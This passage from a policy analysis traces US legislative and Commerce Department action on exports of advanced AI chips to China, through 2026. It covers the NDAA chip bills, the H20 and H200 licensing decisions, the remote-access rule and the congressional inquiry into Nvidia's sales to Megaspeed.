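| GAIN AI | Banks | In the Senate's fiscal 2026 NDAA | Negotiators dropped it in December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH | Mast; Banks and Warren | House Foreign Affairs, 42–2, one present | Agreed for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| Chip Security | Huizenga; Cotton | House Foreign Affairs, 42–0 | Agreed for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
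| MATCH | Ricketts and others in the Senate | House Foreign Affairs approved it | Agreed for the fiscal 2027 NDAA |
| Remote Access Security | Lawler | House, 369–22 | Not in the package as a separate bill |
| SCALE | Moolenaar | Introduced in April 2026 | Not in the package |

### How three bills entered the defense bill

The House passed its fiscal 2027 NDAA in July by 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The three chip bills went into the Senate's version. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, agreed to include them in the manager's amendment, a large package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together.

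News of the agreement came out on July 14. *Tech* (2026), a newsletter item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, noted that the new AI OVERWATCH text had shortened the ban on the best chips from two years to 18 months. But the same day, Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. In September the bill was still stalled, and senators did not expect to return to it until after the November elections.

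The delay gave both sides time to lobby. In August, the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action wrote to Speaker Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise, asking them to keep the bills. Chalfant reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026) that the White House and the tech industry opposed the bills.

### The objections and the replies

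Nvidia's main argument, made by Huang, was that leaving China would hand the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese competitors. Huang also said that fears of military use were overblown. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* contrasts that claim with reporting that China's military had openly sought Nvidia's chips since 2019. Mast replied that Congress would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games, but that they would shape future wars. He named Alibaba and Tencent as buyers with military ties.

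*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that AMD joined Nvidia in asking the administration to remove or soften the provisions. Warren answered that Congress should set export policy by law, so that chip executives could not bargain over it with the White House during trade talks with Beijing.

A broader group of companies objected mainly to the tracking requirement. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a September letter to congressional leaders. The signers feared that foreign customers would stop trusting American products if they believed Washington controlled the technology. Warren defended the requirement, arguing that the government should be able to tell which country a chip has gone to. Nvidia weakened the objection on November 30, when it said it would require some foreign cloud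 customers to use software that can track its processors for government audits.

*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) objected both to chip measures that could harm the industry and to using the defense bill to pass them. The measures' sponsors had little reason to agree. They had already failed to pass the GAIN AI Act as part of one defense bill, and a stand-alone bill would be easier to stop.

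The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML and won a concession. An earlier text would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. The version negotiated by December would allow it with American permission. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line with American ones.

China's embassy in Washington condemned all three bills in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes its spokesman warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. In April, the China committee had quoted Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor industry official, as saying that China was importing chips to catch up and perhaps take the lead. The committee argued that, if that was China's plan, American companies should not help it through the years before it could make its own chips.

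### Scott's approval and the December agreement

Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, could still have blocked the measures because his committee had jurisdiction over export controls. Pressure on him grew in November, after revelations about Nvidia's dealings with the Singapore company Megaspeed. On December 3 he first signaled support for the bills, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He then opened a hearing with Huang, where he said, "If advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

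Huang no longer fought the legislation as openly. At the hearing, Banks asked him how he could now support the effort after Nvidia had lobbied so hard against the GAIN AI Act. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the rules.

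Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. By that account, the AI OVERWATCH text would:

- bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months;
- give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips;
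- address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, the subject of Lawler's bill.

The ban may continue past 18 months. In the January version, it had no end date, but Commerce could not change the thresholds that defined it until at least 24 months after the administration delivered its AI strategy. Meeks described that arrangement as stopping Blackwell sales for at least two years. If the negotiators kept this design, Commerce could loosen the ban after 18 months, but it would otherwise stay in place. The final text will also determine whether existing H200 licenses remain valid.

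President Trump's position was less clear than Scott's. In July the administration had taken no public position on the three bills, and the opposition Chalfant reported in August did not amount to a veto threat. In September a White House spokesman defended Trump's export controls as the most rigorous in modern history. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested on December 3 that he might have to bargain.

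Trump could still veto the whole defense bill. Congress overrode him when he did that in his first term, and in November some Republicans talked of a veto-proof majority for chip controls. But an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, and the House had passed its own defense bill by only four votes. Supporters would need many Democrats who had opposed that bill, so Jeffries's demand for "ironclad" export controls carried more weight than a minority leader's requests usually do.

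## Decisions at the Commerce Department under Biden and Trump

The chip bills would limit the Commerce Department's existing power over chip exports. Since 2023, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has both tightened and loosened controls on those exports without a new law. The committee has therefore taken many of its requests directly to the executive branch.

**Requests and decisions, 2023–2026**

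| What the committee asked for | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| July 2023: restrict the AI chips Nvidia had redesigned for China | October 2023: BIS restricted them |
| December 2023: end licenses for Huawei | May 2024: BIS revoked some |
| January 2024: consider restrictions on G42 | BIS did not list the company |
| January 2025: consider restricting the H20 | April 2025: BIS required a license |
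| July 2025: keep the H20 restriction | August 2025: BIS licensed sales |
| December 2025: the chairman objected to H200 sales | January 2026: BIS opened the way to licenses |
| December 2023: limit Chinese use of American cloud computing | November 2026: BIS issued a rule on remote access |

### Requests to the Biden administration

The first broad U.S. limits on AI chips, issued in October 2022, were based partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by making two models for China, the A800 and H800, with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Both models kept most of their processing power.

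In July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to the administration asking it to close the gap in its chip export controls, and BIS did so in October. It began to judge chips by total processing performance and by performance density, which is processing power relative to the chip's size, so chipmakers could no longer avoid the controls by slowing the connections between chips. The letter probably made little difference, since the press had reported in June that Commerce was preparing to restrict chips modified in this way.

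The committee recommended an end to export licenses for Huawei, but five months later BIS revoked only some of them, including ones that let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips for Huawei's laptops and phones. The administration had reportedly stopped approving most new licenses in January 2023, before the committee held its first hearing. The revocations were more likely a response to Huawei's April 2024 launch of a laptop with a new Intel AI processor, which angered Republicans in both chambers of Congress. Qualcomm lost little, since it already expected Huawei to stop buying its chips.

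Commerce turned down, or at least never acted on, Gallagher's request about G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose ties to Huawei and other Chinese firms he had cited. In April 2024 the administration instead backed a deal in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. The deal gave Gallagher part of what he wanted, but G42 had said before his letter that it was phasing the equipment out.

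### The H20: a restriction that lasted three months

Nvidia designed the H20 after BIS restricted the A800 and H800. It had fewer computing cores than Nvidia's best chips, but its fast memory suited it to inference, or running trained AI models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that rivaled leading American ones at a low reported cost. Late that month Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked Mike Waltz, Trump's national security adviser, to consider restricting the H20 as part of a review of export controls that Trump had ordered. According to press reports that week, Trump officials had already begun discussing the idea.

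On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to ship the H20 to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia disclosed this on April 15 and expected to lose about $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The committee published its report, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, on April 16, so the report can't have caused the restriction, though the January letter may have contributed to it.

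The report's evidence was uneven. Outsiders could check its claims about data and censorship. DeepSeek acknowledged in its privacy policy that it stored user data in China, and the committee cited research linking the service to China Mobile, a state-owned company that American regulators had kept out of the U.S. phone market. By the committee's count, the chatbot altered or suppressed about 85 percent of its answers on subjects such as Taiwan and human rights. The committee based its distillation charge on OpenAI's statement that DeepSeek employees had evaded safeguards to collect the reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't inspect the usage records behind its claim.

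The committee's evidence about chips mattered most for export policy, but it was weaker than its other evidence. The committee cited an outside estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips, half of them H20s. Chinese companies could legally buy H20s at the time, and had been able to buy H800s until October 2023. Only the estimated 10,000 H100s suggested a likely breach of the rules, and the estimate did not show how DeepSeek got them. It was a reasonable argument for tighter rules but weak evidence of smuggling. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's instructions on what it could sell and where.

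In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised it licenses after all. Lutnick tied the change to trade talks in which China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. BIS dropped a license requirement for chip-design software that month in a similar exchange. On July 18 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick that the April decision had been right and that the H20 was well ahead of what China could make itself.

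BIS licensed sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 in August, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the arrangement might conflict with the Constitution, which forbids taxes on exports, and with a statute that bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses. Moolenaar objected that the arrangement gave the government a reason to approve sales. He also proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than its own, an early version of the idea behind his SCALE Act.

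### The H200 decision

Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Moolenaar said that the H200 had 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than China's best chip, and could help China catch up in total computing power. He also warned Nvidia that China would copy its technology and then try to drive it out of business. In January BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. It capped the volume of sales and required testing in the United States.

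The government now collected its share through a tariff. Nvidia would bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, pay 25 percent on entry and then export them to China under license. In a letter (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees called this a disguised and unconstitutional export tax. They also said Commerce had approved sales to Chinese companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses.

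Moolenaar continued to press Lutnick, writing in late January 2026 that Nvidia records obtained by the committee showed the company's engineers helping DeepSeek train models more efficiently. He acknowledged that no public information had tied DeepSeek to China's military at the time. Nvidia answered that the Chinese military had plenty of domestic chips and would not depend on American ones.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that Commerce had approved shipments of thousands of H200 chips to companies including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026). The buyers included companies that the Pentagon links to China's military.

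Some of those buyers had also commented on the conditions for the sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) is the Republican summary of what Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress. Under Secretary Kessler sent Teter the draft conditions in early 2026. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, collected their edits and, at Kessler's request, presented their position on a call with several government agencies. In their heading, the Republicans say Chinese military companies helped "write" the conditions, which goes further than the testimony they summarize. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, and the summary does not establish that Commerce accepted any of the edits. Still, consulting the buyers was an odd way to draft security conditions, since the conditions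 would restrain them.

### The argument over selling some chips

Supporters of selling chips to China make the same argument Huang and Sacks made against the chip bills, that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and deny Huawei a protected market. Supporters also say the revenue would help American companies pay for research. The administration could also reserve the newest chips, the Blackwell and Rubin generations, for other customers.

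The committee replied that sales would help China through the years before it can make enough good chips itself. This argument is strongest for the H200, which was better than anything China could make. The case that the H20 was harmless was also weaker than its reduced core count suggested, because fast memory matters a great deal for inference.

China's behavior complicates both arguments. After BIS approved the H20, Beijing raised security concerns about it, and Chinese companies bought few. H200 sales were also small. A strategy of making China dependent on American chips works only if Beijing lets its companies depend on them. But chips that China declines to buy can't do much to close the gap either, so Trump's two decisions probably did less damage than the committee had feared. The damage could grow if Beijing changed its mind.

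### Chinese companies outside China

By 2026 much of the problem had moved to data centers elsewhere in Asia. Since October 2023, export rules had required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their overseas units. Commerce acted on these units again around the end of May 2026.

In August the committee wrote a letter about chipmakers' checks on their customers. These checks matter because a seller's liability often depends on what it knew. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a seller to ask questions, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this knowledge standard limits companies' responsibility for the final use of their exports. A seller that asks little may therefore be hard to penalize. A license requirement for a whole country instead lets BIS examine the buyer before anything ships.

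### The Nvidia and Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it smuggled some of them into China. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators put the purchases at more than $4.8 billion since June 2024, while Moolenaar has spoken of over $12 billion. Neither figure estimates how much reached China.

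In the fall of 2026, news organizations reported that American officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive of working with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. On November 5, Moolenaar, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chairman Rick Crawford asked Huang to brief their three committees on November 18 (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). A week later they wrote to Huang again and also asked Teter and Kessler to appear. The Select Committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes them calling the affair a "prime example" of why Congress should pass four chip bills in the NDAA.

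Democrats on several committees also told the administration to preserve its records, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, requested briefings from Nvidia and the Commerce Department on November 18.

**The November rule.** BIS announced an interim final rule on remote access on November 15, and it took effect four days later. An interim final rule applies at once, while the agency is still taking comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

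- Exporters need a license for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
- Most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.
- Data centers that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a license.
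- The rule also removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that Biden's Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and Trump's had declined to enforce.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H200s. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was reportedly using in Malaysia would total about a hundred times that amount. The rule thus covers a practice the committee described in April and a gap it raised in December 2023.

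Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote access rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The law firm Wiley Rein called it "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Both descriptions can be right. The letters are very unlikely to have led to the rule, since ten days is very little time to write one this intricate, but the scandal may have hurried its release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule, rather than the Commerce Department, which had received many of the committee's letters. Agencies rarely disclaim their own regulations in this way.

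BIS was less accommodating on another old request. Its rule extending Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries was due to return on November 9 after a year's suspension, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) delayed it until January 10, 2027.

The chairmen and senior Democrats of the China and Foreign Affairs committees questioned Huang under oath on December 1. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling. He said he did not deny reports of smuggling, which he called a "complex problem". In 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Huang defended Nvidia's compliance procedures as strong and said Teter was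 responsible for them.

According to Meeks, Teter did not accept that description when he was questioned the next day. Meeks concluded that nobody had really been in charge. Mast found Teter better informed than Huang and said he had given detailed accounts of Nvidia's customers. Teter said that he had ordered a stop to sales to Megaspeed in October 2025, but that Nvidia may not have told the equipment makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about later blocks on related companies. A distributor that had not been told could sell to a blocked company without anyone at Nvidia breaking the block. Nvidia pointed to new security measures, part of the expanded compliance program that Dille (2026) reported on November 30 in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*.

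The record of Commerce's own conduct is still incomplete. The department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department later took over the case. Democrats allege that Commerce suspended its investigation after Nvidia intervened. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) reports Commerce's reply that it acted "strictly by the book" and lists no public charges as of December 1. Teter testified that he had raised Megaspeed with Kessler, who sent him to the enforcement officials on the case. They told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation. His testimony confirms the contact but does not establish that it changed the investigation.

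Moolenaar and Mast released the full transcript of Huang's interview on December 4, with excerpts and their own captions. According to one caption in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang accepted the need to combat smuggling and to have strong licensing rules for advanced chips. That concession is more useful to the sponsors of the chip bills than his lapses of memory. It came too late to affect the November rule, but in time for the final negotiations over the NDAA.

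### Asking a president of the same party

The committee did best when it asked for something an administration was already considering, as with the redesigned chips in 2023 and the H20 in early 2025. Its objections did not stop Trump when he wanted to sell chips as part of a trade deal or for a share of the revenue. The same pattern would appear if the committee's letters had no effect. The strongest conclusion the dates support is that the committee strengthened the position of officials who already agreed with it. The H20 restriction is the most likely example because the administration was divided.

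Having a Republican president as well as a Republican chairman did not clearly change these results. Gallagher's requests to the Biden administration had met with much the same mix of agreement and refusal. Moolenaar could present his January 2025 request as a contribution to Trump's own review, which may have helped it, but any such advantage was gone by July.

Moolenaar still opposed both the H20 and H200 sales in public, but he was careful to blame Commerce rather than Trump. In the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Joined Face the Nation to Discuss Nvidia and Jensen Huang* (2026), he asks why Commerce had not updated the Entity List for a year and why it so "adamantly opposed" export controls. He credits Trump with barring sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips, and says the legislation he wants would make Trump's policies permanent. Democrats blamed Trump himself. At the December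 3 hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, Warren asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk, and named Huang's "friends in the Trump administration" among those who stood to profit.
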